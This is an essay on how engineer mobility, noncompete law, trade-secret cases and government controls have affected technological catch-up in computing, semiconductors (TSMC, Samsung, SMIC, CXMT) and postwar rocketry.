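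Gilson agrees that movement between firms made the difference but thinks that the law came before the culture. Every company would like to hire from its rivals and keep its own people, so no company wants to be the only one to give up noncompetes. California's ban solved this problem by applying to all of them at once. This effect was accidental, since the legislators of the 1870s were trying to combine Spanish, Mexican and English law into a single legal system, long before there was a technology industry. Gilson does not advise every state to copy California, because easier copying also reduces the reward for inventing something first, and whether the benefits outweigh that loss depends on the industry.

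*Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2006) used monthly survey data from 20 large metropolitan areas to test whether people in Silicon Valley change jobs more often than people elsewhere. College-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed employers more often than those in computer clusters outside California. Rates were similar in California's other computer clusters, which suggests that state law plays some part. But outside the computer industry, Californians changed jobs no more often than other Americans, although the same state law covers them. The study had no direct evidence on noncompetes and could not rule out local culture as an explanation.

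The legal contrast between the two states was also less sharp than Gilson's argument implies. Massachusetts courts enforced a noncompete only as far as it protected trade secrets, confidential information or customer goodwill. From 1968 they refused to enforce one if the employee's position and salary had changed significantly since the start of the job. Californian employers had other ways to keep staff, such as stock that employees lost if they left early. They could also sue. In 1996 the chipmaker AMD won a court order that kept more than twelve former employees out of certain jobs at Hyundai.

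Some Boston engineers also left their employers. Engineers from Digital Equipment Corporation, the region's leading computer maker, founded Data General in 1968, and engineers from Honeywell founded Prime in 1972. Interviews at 22 Massachusetts computer firms, covering 1965 to 1975, found that half the firms' products came directly from technology that people had brought from previous employers. This is hard to reconcile with Saxenian's statement that leaving a large Boston company for a promising start-up was "virtually unheard of".

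A simpler explanation for the reversal is that Silicon Valley led in microprocessors, which manufacturers could put into almost anything, while Boston specialised in minicomputers, which personal computers soon replaced. Noncompetes may have made it harder for Boston to adapt, but a comparison of two regions cannot show how much.

Noncompetes can also discourage workers from changing jobs in states that do not enforce them. Starr reports that workers in these states cite a noncompete as a reason for refusing a competitor's offer about as often as workers in states that enforce the clauses. Firms in the non-enforcing states are twice as likely to remind workers of the clause once a competitor has made an offer. In one experiment, telling workers that their noncompete was unenforceable made them more open to moving, though some still feared a lawsuit or felt bound by their promise. Studies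 that compare states by their laws may therefore understate how much noncompetes restrict movement.

### Fairchild and its spin-offs

Silicon Valley's chip industry grew largely through spin-offs. In 1957 a group of engineers left Shockley's transistor company and founded Fairchild Semiconductor. Two years later Fairchild's general manager, Ed Baldwin, left to start Rheem Semiconductor and took ten key people with him. Fairchild sued, claiming among other things that they had taken its process manual, or "cook book". The manual was later returned by post in a plain envelope with no return address. One of Rheem's key people eventually told a journalist that the story was true, but said the court was less impressed by it after hearing how Fairchild's founders had treated Shockley.

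Scores of other companies followed, including Intel. Gordon Moore, who co-founded Fairchild and Intel, recalled in 2016 that every new product idea at Fairchild seemed to produce several spin-offs. The Computer History Museum's *Fairchild, Fairchildren, and the Family Tree of Silicon Valley* puts Fairchild's peak market value at no more than $2.5 billion and cites an estimate of over $2 trillion for its surviving descendants. Comparing one company's peak with the value of many companies decades later exaggerates the difference, but the region clearly gained far more from Fairchild's staff than Fairchild did.

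Klepper (2009), in *The Origin and Growth of Industry Clusters*, offers a rival explanation of Silicon Valley's success. Klepper studied the origins of 623 firms that began making integrated circuits between 1965 and 1987, and of 725 carmakers that entered the American industry between 1895 and 1966. Better firms produced more spin-offs, and those spin-offs performed better too. Since founders seldom moved far, one outstanding early firm could fill a region with strong companies, as Fairchild did in Silicon Valley and Olds Motor Works did in Detroit. None of the first 69 American carmakers started in the Detroit area. Olds became the first there in 1901, and by 1910 the area had seven of the ten largest producers and 65 percent of the market.

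Klepper concludes that the competence founders brought from their previous firms mattered more than any regional advantage. But Klepper accepts that local conditions may have had some influence, because firms in Detroit and Silicon Valley also produced spin-offs at an unusually high rate. The law could be one such condition, since Michigan banned noncompetes in 1905 and both clusters therefore grew up largely under a ban. If so, the law would help to explain why there were so many spin-offs, while the founders' experience would explain why they were good. Whether or not the law mattered, a leader's strongest followers may be firms founded by its former staff.

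### What happens when a state changes its law

Studying the same state before and after a legal change avoids many of the problems of comparing regions. Michigan provided an unusually clean natural experiment. In March 1985 the state passed a general reform of its antitrust law, which also repealed the 1905 ban on noncompetes. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, read more than twenty pages of legislative analysis and found no mention of noncompetes as a motive. One Michigan lawyer told them the change came "out of the blue". The repeal was therefore unlikely to be a response to anything inventors or their employers were already doing.

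Marx and colleagues used patents to follow inventors from one employer to another. They compared Michigan with other states that still refused to enforce noncompetes, and accounted for changes in the car industry. After 1985, Michigan's inventors became less mobile relative to inventors in the other states. The drop was sharpest for inventors with firm-specific skills and for those who specialised in a narrow technical field. A general programmer can find work in an industry that the noncompete does not cover, but a specialist in speech recognition mostly gets offers from direct competitors. Noncompetes therefore seem to hold back the people from whom a follower would learn most.

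Hawaii did the opposite in 2015, when it banned noncompetes for workers at technology businesses. *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian et al., 2022) found that the ban raised these workers' mobility by 11 percent and the pay of new hires by 4 percent.

Neither result shows what happened to innovation. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023) studied that directly in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, which they designed partly to answer Barnett and Sichelman's criticisms of earlier research. They scored every state's law for each year from 1991 to 2014 on seven points, such as how much an employer has to prove and whether a judge may rewrite an unreasonable clause, and found 73 changes. Nine in ten came from court decisions, which usually began with a dispute between one employer and one worker and so had little to do with the state's economy. In 2002, for example,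 a court ruled under Virginia law that a noncompete signed after hiring was not binding if all the worker got in return was keeping their job.

For their main estimate, Johnson and colleagues compared 15 states that changed their law with 11 that never did, from four years before each change to ten years after it. They left out California, Washington and Vermont, where patenting was already following a very different trend. An average-sized increase in enforceability reduced patenting by 16 to 18 percent, with each patent weighted by how often later patents cited it. The loss grew over the ten years. Patenting fell in only ten of the 15 states, but adding the three omitted states did not weaken the result.

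Reinmuth and Rockall (2023), in *Innovation through Inventor Mobility*, used a different record of legal changes and reached a similar conclusion. Corporate patenting fell by about 14 percent within five years of a typical increase in enforceability. The drop was 32 percent in young technical fields and 13 percent in older ones. Productivity at publicly traded firms fell too, by about 6 percent after five years. The two teams' estimates of the effect on patents are close, but their findings on other effects conflict.

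| Effect of a typical increase in enforceability | Johnson and colleagues | Reinmuth and Rockall |
|---|---|---|
| Patents weighted by citations | Down 16 to 18 percent | Down about 14 percent |
| Inventors changing employers | Down 3.5 percent | Down 31 percent |
| Formation of new businesses | Down 3.1 percent in innovative industries | Little evidence of a significant fall |

Measurement error explains part of the gap in the second row. A move shows up in patent data only if the inventor patents again, so stricter noncompetes, which reduce patenting, make the fall in moves look larger than it is. Johnson and colleagues estimated this error by simulating random job changes at a constant 8 percent a year and counting how many would have appeared in the patent record. The error accounted for about two-thirds of the apparent fall in moves. Their corrected figure is close to the result from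 Census records of job changes in innovative industries, which do not depend on patents. Reinmuth and Rockall's 31 percent figure may include some of the same error.

If the lower figure is right, patents fell more than four times as much as movement did. That would mean either that each move contributes a great deal to innovation or that noncompetes also reduce innovation in other ways, perhaps by weakening employees' incentive to develop ideas they cannot take elsewhere. Johnson and colleagues found that patenting fell most in the technologies where movement fell most, but they accept that some third factor could have caused both.

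### Fewer inventions, or less sharing?

Patents can fall without firms inventing less, because a firm that can stop its staff from leaving may keep ideas secret instead of patenting them. Johnson and colleagues therefore looked at medicines and medical devices, where firms patent nearly everything because competitors can easily copy a finished product. Patents fell there too, though that estimate is less certain. The share of public companies that reported having valuable trade secrets hardly changed. Reinmuth and Rockall add that a shift to secrecy should have reduced process patents more than product patents, since a manufacturing process is easier to hide, but the mix stayed much the same.

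Inventors might also have taken their ideas to other states. Johnson and colleagues cite research showing that more inventors left Michigan after 1985, but Reinmuth and Rockall found no meaningful rise in moves between states when they studied many legal changes together. Johnson and colleagues tested the possibility by comparing technologies instead of states, since some technologies happened to have many of their inventors in states that later tightened their rules. Nationwide patenting in those technologies fell, which would not have happened if invention had only moved to other states. The size of the drop implies that patenting would fall by 23 percent if every state tightened its law by the average amount. A state that restricts movement apparently harms innovation in other states too.

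Firms therefore probably did invent less, and both teams think this was largely because firms learned less from one another. To test this, Johnson and colleagues separated patents that cite at least one other American firm from patents that cite none. If noncompetes stop know-how from spreading, they should mainly reduce inventions that build on other firms' work. They estimate that an average-sized increase in enforceability cut patents citing other firms by roughly 12 percent and the rest by 4 percent. This difference was not statistically significant over ten years, but it was larger and closer to significance over the first five. Reinmuth and Rockall similarly found that firms cited their own patents more and other firms' patents less.

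This evidence does not fully separate lost diffusion from lost invention, because less diffusion can lead to less invention. A firm that learns less from its rivals this year has less to build on next year, even when it works entirely from its own ideas. Johnson and colleagues suggest this may be why the difference between the two groups of patents was smaller over ten years than over five.

### The case for keeping people in place

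Johnson and colleagues found some support for the argument that firms invest more when their staff cannot leave for a rival. After an average-sized increase in enforceability, publicly traded firms spent 10.4 percent more on research and development relative to their assets. Yet they produced 27 percent fewer patents, presumably because they could no longer draw as easily on what other firms knew.

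Other researchers disagree about which kinds of investment rise. Johnson and colleagues report that Jeffers (2023) found more spending on buildings and equipment but no change in research spending, along with fewer new firms. Conti (2014) studied legal changes in Texas and Florida and found that firms took on riskier research projects when they could enforce noncompetes more easily. That would be an advantage, since a firm may hesitate to try something ambitious if its staff can leave with the results. But Xiao (2022) found that stricter enforcement in the medical device industry encouraged inventions that built on existing knowledge and discouraged ones that departed from it. The difference may come from the industry or the particular legal changes.

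Firms' behaviour suggests that they often place little value on enforcing noncompetes. In 2020 Washington state stopped employers from enforcing them against anyone earning less than $100,000 a year. An employer could keep the right to enforce one against a worker earning $99,000 by giving that worker a small raise. Starr and two co-authors searched pay records for nearly every worker in the state and found no sign that firms did this, even in technical industries. However, the result concerns workers near the threshold, and a company might pay much more to keep a leading researcher from joining a rival.

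Noncompetes can also change where people go without stopping them from leaving. Mueller, in *Non-Compete Agreements and Labor Allocation Across Product Markets*, followed about 600,000 American inventors between 1976 and 2018. When states made noncompetes easier to enforce, an extra 1.5 in every 100 inventors moved to a different industry each year, an increase of 35 percent. Their skills fitted their new employers' technology less well, and they became less productive than similar inventors who stayed put. Inventors choose whether to move, so that comparison alone can't prove that changing industry made them less productive. But Mueller also found lower productivity among all inventors exposed to the stricter laws, including those who didn't move, than among inventors elsewhere.

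An employee who leaves for another industry is much less dangerous to a leading company than one who joins a direct competitor. A noncompete can therefore protect the company's lead even when the employee leaves anyway and the economy loses the use of some of that person's skills.

### Does free movement narrow leads?

Most of this research supports the claim that mobility raises total innovation, at least when American states reduce enforcement from the levels they have had since the 1990s. Reinmuth and Rockall add that some enforcement might still help. None of these studies directly tests whether mobility narrows leads, because none measured how far one firm was behind another.

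In the lead equation, stricter noncompetes can slow both firms' progress without lengthening the lead. The lead settles at 6 months in the baseline example. It settles at 5.7 months if stricter noncompetes slow both firms' research by 14 percent, in line with the fall in patents that Reinmuth and Rockall found, and reduce learning through movers by a quarter.

The result changes if the follower slows more than the leader. Reinmuth and Rockall estimate that patenting fell by 23 percent at firms with venture capital funding. If the follower's pace drops by that much and the leader's by 14 percent, the lead settles at about 7.1 months. Patents are a crude measure of pace, and the reduction in learning is invented, so these figures only illustrate why it is important to know which firms slow the most.

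There is some evidence that followers gain more than leaders from free movement. Johnson and colleagues found that stricter enforcement of noncompete agreements reduced start-ups' patents about twice as much as other companies' patents, although the estimate for other companies was less precise. Citations to other firms also fell, which suggests that followers of every size learned less. Both effects would lengthen an established leader's lead, so free movement should usually shorten it. But in a young field the leader may be a start-up, and free movement may then help it pull further ahead by hiring from larger, slower firms.

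Which law matters also depends on who is racing. Two firms in the same state operate under the same rules on changing jobs, so a change in those rules affects both. Silicon Valley and Boston had different rules, and Silicon Valley, the follower, had the more permissive ones. Some technologists left Boston to start firms in California, but Silicon Valley's engineers mostly moved between Californian companies. Silicon Valley's rise is therefore better evidence that free movement helps a region innovate than that it transfers a leader's knowledge to its followers.

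### No-poach pacts

Companies that cannot enforce noncompetes can try to limit job changes by agreeing not to recruit one another's staff. Starting in 2005, Apple, Google, Intel and several other technology companies made secret no-poach pacts of this kind. A worker has to sign a noncompete, but a no-poach pact can restrict people who have never heard of it. The US Department of Justice investigated, and in 2010 the companies settled and ended the pacts.

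In *Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley*, the economist Matthew Gibson used salaries that workers had reported on Glassdoor to compare the companies involved in the pacts with other employers, before and after the investigation. Gibson found that the pacts had reduced salaries by about 5.6 percent, so competing offers must have been keeping pay up. The estimate does not measure how much know-how would have moved without the pacts, since many workers get a raise by threatening to leave and then stay.

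A no-poach pact restricts recruiting only among its members. Apple's agreement with Google did not stop start-ups from hiring Apple's engineers. It could have helped outsiders, because they faced less competition for people whose pay the pact had held down. No-poach pacts are therefore better suited to preserving the ranking among a few leading companies than to keeping those companies' knowledge from outsiders.

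### American law after the failed federal ban

In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, announced a rule that would have banned nearly all noncompetes nationwide. A federal court in Texas set the rule aside in August, before it took effect. The FTC appealed, but dropped the appeal in September 2025 and said it would challenge individual employers' noncompetes instead. The states therefore still decide whether most noncompetes are enforceable.

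Between 2014 and 2019, state legislatures passed 19 changes that made noncompetes harder to enforce and six that made them easier to enforce. A 2018 Massachusetts law banned noncompetes for some categories of worker and required employers to give notice of the rest. Many of the newer limits protect mainly lower-paid workers. In July 2025, for example, Virginia extended its ban to everyone entitled to overtime pay under federal law, a group that excludes most salaried researchers and engineers.

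Florida's 2025 CHOICE Act, by contrast, lets employers impose noncompetes of up to four years on people who earn more than twice the average wage in their county. That is long enough for much of a specialist's knowledge to go out of date before a competitor can use it.

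## How did chipmakers use hired engineers to catch up?

Taiwan, South Korea and China all built chip industries with the help of engineers who had trained or worked at leading firms. Because these engineers crossed borders, their moves could change one country's lead over another, unlike most moves within Silicon Valley. Patent citations confirm that chip engineers carry know-how abroad, but company histories also give dates, so we can measure the leads in years. It is harder to tell how much of the catching up the engineers caused, because each country also had licences, government support or imported machines.

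### Taiwan and RCA

In the early 1970s Taiwan assembled chips for foreign companies but had little ability to make its own. Pan Wen-yuan, an engineer at the American electronics company RCA, told Taiwan's economics minister that establishing the technology there would take four years and $10 million, according to the South China Morning Post's *Taiwan became top chip manufacturer with US help. Can it stay there?* The state-backed Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) signed a licence agreement with RCA in March 1976. Taiwan Today reports that ITRI sent 19 young engineers to train at RCA's plants a month later. They spent a year learning design, manufacturing and testing.

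Taiwan Insight's *A Short History of Semiconductor Technology in Taiwan* (2024) says the planners wanted ITRI to acquire the whole manufacturing capability, including a demonstration factory that could sell its chips abroad. They had rejected a turn-key factory, which a foreign supplier builds and hands over ready to run. Robert Tsao, an early ITRI employee who later ran the chipmaker UMC, told the Computer History Museum (2012) that ITRI built the demonstration factory while its people were learning in America. The returning engineers therefore had somewhere to use their new skills. According to Futu News, RCA also agreed to pass on its later improvements and buy back some of the wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are made.

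But RCA's technology was already old. Chipmakers fit more onto a chip by shrinking its features. The process RCA supplied had features of 7.5 microns (thousandths of a millimetre), while Intel's 8086 processor, released in 1978, had features of about 3 microns. By the time ITRI had absorbed RCA's process, Taiwan had learned to make chips, but it was still far behind the leading American and Japanese firms, which had reached 1.5 microns.

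Taiwan then recruited someone much more senior, Morris Chang, who had worked at Texas Instruments for 25 years. He became head of ITRI in 1985 and two years later founded TSMC to make chips to other companies' designs. The National Academies' *21st Century Manufacturing* (2013) quotes a study that found most of TSMC's early managers were Chang's former colleagues from Texas Instruments. They brought experience of running a large chip business, which a year's training could not provide.

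Money and licences mattered too. Taiwan's government put up about half of TSMC's starting capital, and the Dutch company Philips contributed more than a quarter, along with technology and patent licences. TSMC did not clearly overtake Intel until about 2018, 42 years after the RCA agreement. RCA's training got Taiwan into the industry, but decades of investment and research put it in the lead. RCA's know-how can't explain much of that lead, since RCA had it too and left the chip business in the 1980s.

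### Samsung's returning engineers

Samsung caught up in memory chips within nine years of deciding, in 1983, to concentrate on DRAM, the working memory of computers. In 1974 it had bought into a small Korean chipmaker founded by Kang Ki-dong, who had worked at a Motorola plant in Arizona, according to SemiWiki. Samsung's first DRAM stored 64 kilobits and came out about four years after the first American and Japanese 64-kilobit chips. In 1992 Samsung became the first company to develop a 64-megabit chip, according to Fox Business' *How Samsung Got Into the Chip Business*.

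Many of the people behind this rise had trained in the United States. Lee Jong Gil had a doctorate from Notre Dame and six years' experience at American electronics firms when Samsung persuaded him to return (Los Angeles Times, 1994). He joined a team of mostly US-trained Koreans and later headed the research centre that produced the first fully working 256-megabit DRAM in August 1994.

Samsung also used Japanese engineers. Accounts of the period describe employees of Japanese chipmakers who flew to Korea at weekends to advise Samsung for pay. Because this work was informal and often secret, it is hard to estimate how many engineers took part or what they contributed.

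Samsung's early technology came from licences as well as recruits. The company licensed its first DRAM design from Micron, then a small American firm, and, according to IMD's case study of Samsung, built its first plant in less than a year. Licences explain less about the later chips, because there was no existing 256-megabit design to license. By then the recruits were doing original research, so they were raising the pace of Samsung's own research (s in the lead equation) as well as helping it learn from the leaders.

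Samsung also had the money to keep going, and some luck. The Los Angeles Times article *A New Force in Chip Wars* reports that a trade agreement between the United States and Japan raised memory chip prices, making it easier for Korean firms to profit. Kwon Oh-hyun, a former Samsung chairman, argues in The Asia Business Daily's *DRAM Top Contributor Kwon Oh-hyun* that Samsung could invest boldly during downturns because its owners ran it, while Japan's salaried managers held back. Kwon is not a neutral judge of Samsung's management, but Japan's chipmakers lost their lead despite having plenty of skilled engineers, so skill alone cannot explain the result.

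### Liang Mong-song at Samsung

Liang Mong-song's career comes closest to a test of how much one engineer can help a chipmaker catch up, because he joined two chipmakers that were behind, one after the other. He worked at TSMC for nearly 20 years and left in 2009 after missing a promotion, according to AppleInsider. In July 2011, after his noncompete had expired, he joined Samsung's division for processors and other non-memory chips.

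At that time Samsung was about a year behind TSMC. In early 2015 Samsung began mass-producing 14-nanometre chips, a few months before TSMC did the same with its equivalent 16-nanometre chips. Both used FinFETs, which Liang had helped TSMC develop. These transistors have a raised fin that reduces current leakage.

TSMC sued Liang for passing on its secrets. 9to5Mac's *Trade secrets stolen from TSMC helped Samsung win Apple's A9 chip business* reports that outside experts compared TSMC's and Samsung's manufacturing processes for the court. Samsung had developed earlier processes in an alliance with IBM, but according to CommonWealth Magazine, one part of Samsung's 28-nanometre transistors had a diamond shape like TSMC's instead of IBM's U shape. The two firms' 14- and 16-nanometre products were even more alike, and the experts thought it could be hard to tell their chips apart by structure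 alone.

In August 2015, Taiwan's Supreme Court overturned a ruling that had upheld Liang's right to work for Samsung, because his work there would severely damage TSMC's competitiveness, according to Display Daily's *TSMC Wins Ruling Against Former Executive*. The court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of the year. It also barred him from disclosing TSMC's secrets or information about its research staff, which Samsung could have used to recruit more of them, as TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015) explains. But Samsung was already making 14-nanometre chips by then, so a ban of about four months could not restore TSMC's lead.

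The similarities are good evidence that know-how reached Samsung, though some of them could have come from taking apart TSMC's chips or buying machines from the same suppliers. Samsung also had a large research staff and profits from memory chips to pay for the work. TSMC had regained the lead by 2018.

### Liang at SMIC, and the limits of hiring

Liang became co-chief executive of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, in October 2017. The table shows roughly when each company began making each generation of chips in volume. Generation names are partly marketing, so the comparisons are rough.

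| Generation | TSMC | Samsung | SMIC | SMIC's lag behind TSMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | Late 2011 | 2012–13 | 2015 | About 4 years |
| 16/14 nm | Mid-2015 | Early 2015 | Late 2019 | Over 4 years |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 2018–19 | 2021 | About 3 years |
| 5 nm | 2020 | 2020 | Not fully matched by late 2025 | Over 5 years |

SMIC's 14-nanometre chips appeared in 2019, two years after Liang joined, and its first 7-nanometre chip followed in 2021. That was a small, simple chip for mining Bitcoin. SMIC's first 7-nanometre phone processor appeared in 2023, about five years after TSMC's. Liang shared the credit in a resignation letter of December 2020, though he ended up staying. He wrote that more than 2,000 engineers had worked under him on the generations from 28 to 7 nanometres.

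SMIC's progress slowed when it needed an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine and could not buy one. Lithography machines print a chip's pattern with light, and EUV machines, the most advanced, use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them. SMIC ordered one in 2018, but the Dutch government, under American pressure, did not let ASML deliver it. SMIC has to use older machines with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, which can print very fine patterns only by splitting them over several exposures. The exposures have to line up almost perfectly, so every extra one raises costs and adds another chance to ruin the chip.

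TSMC had made its first 7-nanometre chips without EUV machines, so SMIC could hire engineers with relevant experience. But TSMC and Samsung both used EUV for their 5-nanometre chips, and no rival had mass-produced such chips without it, so SMIC could not hire anyone who had done so. In late 2025 TechInsights found that SMIC's newest process still packed features less densely than the 5-nanometre processes its rivals had introduced in 2020.

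China has also tried to overcome its shortage of lithography machines by hiring engineers. By late 2025, a Chinese team that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, but it had not yet produced working chips. Engineers who know lithography can help build a substitute, but that takes far longer than hiring someone to run a machine the company already owns.

### CXMT and Samsung's recipe

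ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), founded in 2016, is the leading Chinese maker of DRAM. Its share of the world market grew from 1 percent in 2022 to 7.6 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to *China's CXMT Stole Samsung's Semiconductor Technology* (Son, Lee and Kim, 2026). That made it the fourth-largest producer.

South Korean prosecutors say that a Samsung researcher who was about to join CXMT copied out by hand hundreds of steps in Samsung's manufacturing process, including the equipment and settings for each. In their account, CXMT used the notes to reconstruct the process, adapted it to its own machines and began producing 10-nanometre-class DRAM in 2023 (Yang, 2025, *S. Korea Charges 10 with Leaking DRAM Technology to China's CXMT*). Samsung had spent 1.6 trillion won developing this technology. The prosecutors also say that CXMT obtained know-how from SK hynix, South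 Korea's other big memory maker, through one of SK hynix's suppliers.

If this account is right, the recipe saved CXMT a great deal of research but did not let it catch up quickly. CXMT had the notes by September 2016, the year Samsung began making this class of chip, and needed about seven more years to reach production. The delay may have been shorter. AnandTech's *ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is Ramping up Chinese DRAM Using Qimonda IP* reported that in 2019 CXMT was already processing about 20,000 wafers a month with 10-nanometre-class technology. That label covers several generations, so the two accounts may refer to different chips.

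The trials also produced evidence about what particular recruits added. CXMT's plan grew from 536 steps to 615 after the company hired an expert in ion implantation, which adds impurities to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. Prosecutors suggested to a former Samsung employee on trial that the new steps came from Samsung. He replied that he had only suspected it, according to Lee Ki-jong (2026) of ZDNet Korea. A good specialist might also have added steps from general experience.

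At his first trial, the same defendant said that former Samsung engineers could reconstruct such a plan from memory. On appeal he called this impossible, which implies that anyone copying Samsung's plan needed written records. Chae Seok-won (2026) of the Korean site Wikitree also reports that a former Samsung manager admitted on appeal that CXMT's process was Samsung's. Admissions by defendants seeking shorter sentences are weak evidence on their own.

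CXMT also had lawful sources. It licensed and bought DRAM patents that had belonged to Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker. SemiAnalysis reports that CXMT also had 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's documents and hired Karl-Heinz Kuesters, who had led DRAM development there. Kuesters could give CXMT the same kind of help that the laser builders Collins studied needed, advising it on which of Qimonda's design choices to keep and how to mass-produce a memory cell that worked in the laboratory.

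CXMT also had a lot of state money and could buy foreign machines. The case of Fujian Jinhua, another Chinese memory maker, shows how important the machines were. An engineer who left Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary for UMC had downloaded about 900 confidential files, which UMC tried to use in developing DRAM with Jinhua. In 2018 the United States cut Jinhua off from American equipment, and its plans for mass production collapsed. UMC later admitted trade-secret theft and paid a $60 million fine, while an American court acquitted Jinhua. Jinhua and CXMT differed in other ways, but both had access to experienced engineers and only CXMT kept its access to the machines.

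In late 2025, an analyst quoted by Caixin Global (2025) said that CXMT's newest memory chips met mainstream standards, but that its manufacturing process still trailed those of its foreign competitors.

### Prosecutions in South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea treats advanced DRAM as a national core technology, and people who leak such technology abroad can go to prison for up to 15 years. Samsung also restricts its employees' moves to competitors, but CXMT set up a fake fertiliser company to get around this, according to Financial News' *'Economic Spies' Undermining the Future* (2025). CXMT offered recruits two to four times their previous salary. It told its Korean staff to assume that Samsung and South Korea's intelligence service were always nearby, and to send four heart symbols if the police arrested them.

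The sentences in the CXMT cases have been well below the maximum. Prosecutors sought 20 years for a former Samsung manager named Kim. The trial court imposed seven, an appeal court reduced this to six, and a retrial in April 2026 set the sentence at six years and four months, according to Asia Today's *Ex-Samsung manager gets 6 years, 4 months in chip leak case*. In October 2026 the Seoul High Court reduced another former employee's sentence from seven years to five, partly because he had not worked directly on development and had testified in related cases. CXMT had paid him 2.9 billion won over six years, according to MDToday's *Former Researcher Sentenced to Seven Years in Prison*.

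South Korean courts have also made prosecution easier. In January 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that acquiring, disclosing and using a trade secret can each be a separate crime, even among accomplices (Yoon & Yang, *Korean Supreme Court Recognizes Separate Offenses*, 2026). In August 2026 an appeal court upheld an 18-month sentence for a former SK hynix employee who had leaked image-sensor technology to Chinese companies while applying for work (Wang, *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets*, 2026).

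These punishments came too late to protect the lead. CXMT obtained the recipe in 2016, and courts were still hearing the cases ten years later. Son and colleagues want courts to be able to stop a company from using disputed technology before prosecutors bring charges, though a South Korean order would be hard to enforce against a factory in China. They also recommend better pay and careers for experienced engineers, since restrictions alone will not keep them. Financial News counted 27 cases of technology leaking abroad in 2024, up from 12 in 2022, but stricter policing could explain some of the increase.

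Taiwan has moved from civil lawsuits like the one against Liang to national security law. In 2022 it made economic espionage involving core technologies a crime, with sentences of up to 12 years, and required some people doing government-funded work on such technologies to get permission before visiting China. The first chip case under this law concerned TSMC's 2-nanometre process. In April 2026 a court sentenced a former TSMC engineer to ten years in prison, according to Parameter. Two other former engineers received sentences of three and two years and did not appeal.

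The secrets in this case went to a supplier from a friendly country rather than to a Chinese chipmaker. The recipient was the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese chip equipment maker. The court ordered the subsidiary to pay NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the government, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*.

### The American rule of October 2022

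From 12 October 2022, the United States required its citizens and permanent residents to have a licence to support the development or production of advanced chips at Chinese factories, whether or not they had taken any secrets. For DRAM, the rule covered processes of 18 nanometres or less, the class of chip CXMT was trying to make. Fortune (2022) reported that American export controls on China had never before applied to individuals.

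The rule affected senior people. Beijing Review (2022), a Chinese state magazine, cited a Wall Street Journal count of at least 43 American citizens working as senior executives at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. Many had worked in the American industry before moving to China. YMTC, China's main maker of flash memory, asked employees with US citizenship or green cards to leave, according to TechSpot's *The US is allowing some Americans to continue working*. Some Americans could keep working, while others reportedly had to choose between their job and their citizenship.

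American equipment makers also withdrew their staff. IDTechEx's *The Impact of Newly Added US Sanctions on the Chinese Semiconductor Sector* (2022) reported that Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research stopped servicing the affected customers, and that American employees resigned from CXMT and YMTC. Chipmakers rely on these suppliers to install, adjust and repair their machines, so the rule on personnel also made the chipmakers' equipment less useful.

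Nobody has isolated the rule's effect on China's progress. It came into force in the same month as new restrictions on equipment and chips, so any slowdown could have come from those instead. The departures probably hurt Chinese chipmakers, because Singh and Agrawal found that much of what a firm gains from a recruit comes from that person's own continuing work. Yet SMIC's 7-nanometre phone processor appeared the following year, and CXMT's market share grew more than sevenfold after the rule took effect. Losing American staff did not stop either company, though it may have slowed them. By 2022 Chinese companies had many experienced engineers who were not American and could stay.

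## What did moving, keeping and expelling rocket engineers change?

Most of the engineers who helped chipmakers catch up chose to move, but governments often decided whether rocket engineers moved. After 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union each took some of Germany's rocket engineers, and in the 1950s the United States confined and then expelled one of the leading rocket scientists in the country.

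In 1945 Germany was years ahead of everyone else in large rockets. Its V-2 was the first long-range ballistic missile. Defeat ended Germany's research, so another country that mastered the V-2 would have caught up with Germany. After that, the German engineers could help their new employers only by designing something better than the V-2.

### Von Braun's group in the United States

Wernher von Braun, who had directed the V-2's development, surrendered to the Americans with most of his senior colleagues. On 20 July 1945 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff set up Project Overcast to hold and use German specialists. It was renamed Project Paperclip in March 1946, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Paperclip*. The programme was partly defensive, because keeping the scientists in the United States denied them to the Soviet Union, as the historian Brian Crim explains in National Geographic's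 *Operation Paperclip*. About 1,500 German and Austrian specialists came between 1945 and 1962, according to Crim's essay for the Library of Social Science, *Wernher von Braun’s “Rocket Team” and America’s Military-Industrial Complex*. Ninety percent of them stayed for good.

The Americans took documents and hardware too. The historian Douglas O'Reagan reports that they screened about three billion pages from German factories and research institutes. He says these programmes often ignored the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer's idea that the best way to send information was to wrap it up in a person. The US Army captured about 100 V-2s, roughly five times as many as the Soviet Union did, and launched 64 of them in New Mexico between 1946 and 1952.

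At first von Braun's group had little to do beyond those launches, because the United States had no programme for larger rockets. That changed in 1950, when the Army moved the group to Redstone Arsenal in Alabama and the Korean War raised military spending. Because the Germans had moved as a team, they were able to recreate the working methods of Peenemünde, their wartime research centre, designing and building rockets in-house instead of leaving most of the work to contractors. One of the team's rockets launched the first American satellite, Explorer 1, on 31 January 1958, and its Saturn V carried astronauts to the Moon in 1969.

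### Gröttrup's group in the Soviet Union

The underground V-2 factory was in the Soviet zone of Germany, but by the time Soviet engineers arrived, its leading staff had gone and key documents were missing. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists*, one of those engineers, Boris Chertok, sent recruiters into the American zone with offers of good pay, food and the chance to stay in Germany. Among the few who accepted was Helmut Gröttrup, an expert on the V-2's guidance system, who took charge of hundreds of Germans redrawing the V-2's plans and restarting production. The historian Christoph Mick, in *Serving Two Dictators*, judges that in 1946 Gröttrup had more influence over his work than von Braun had over his.

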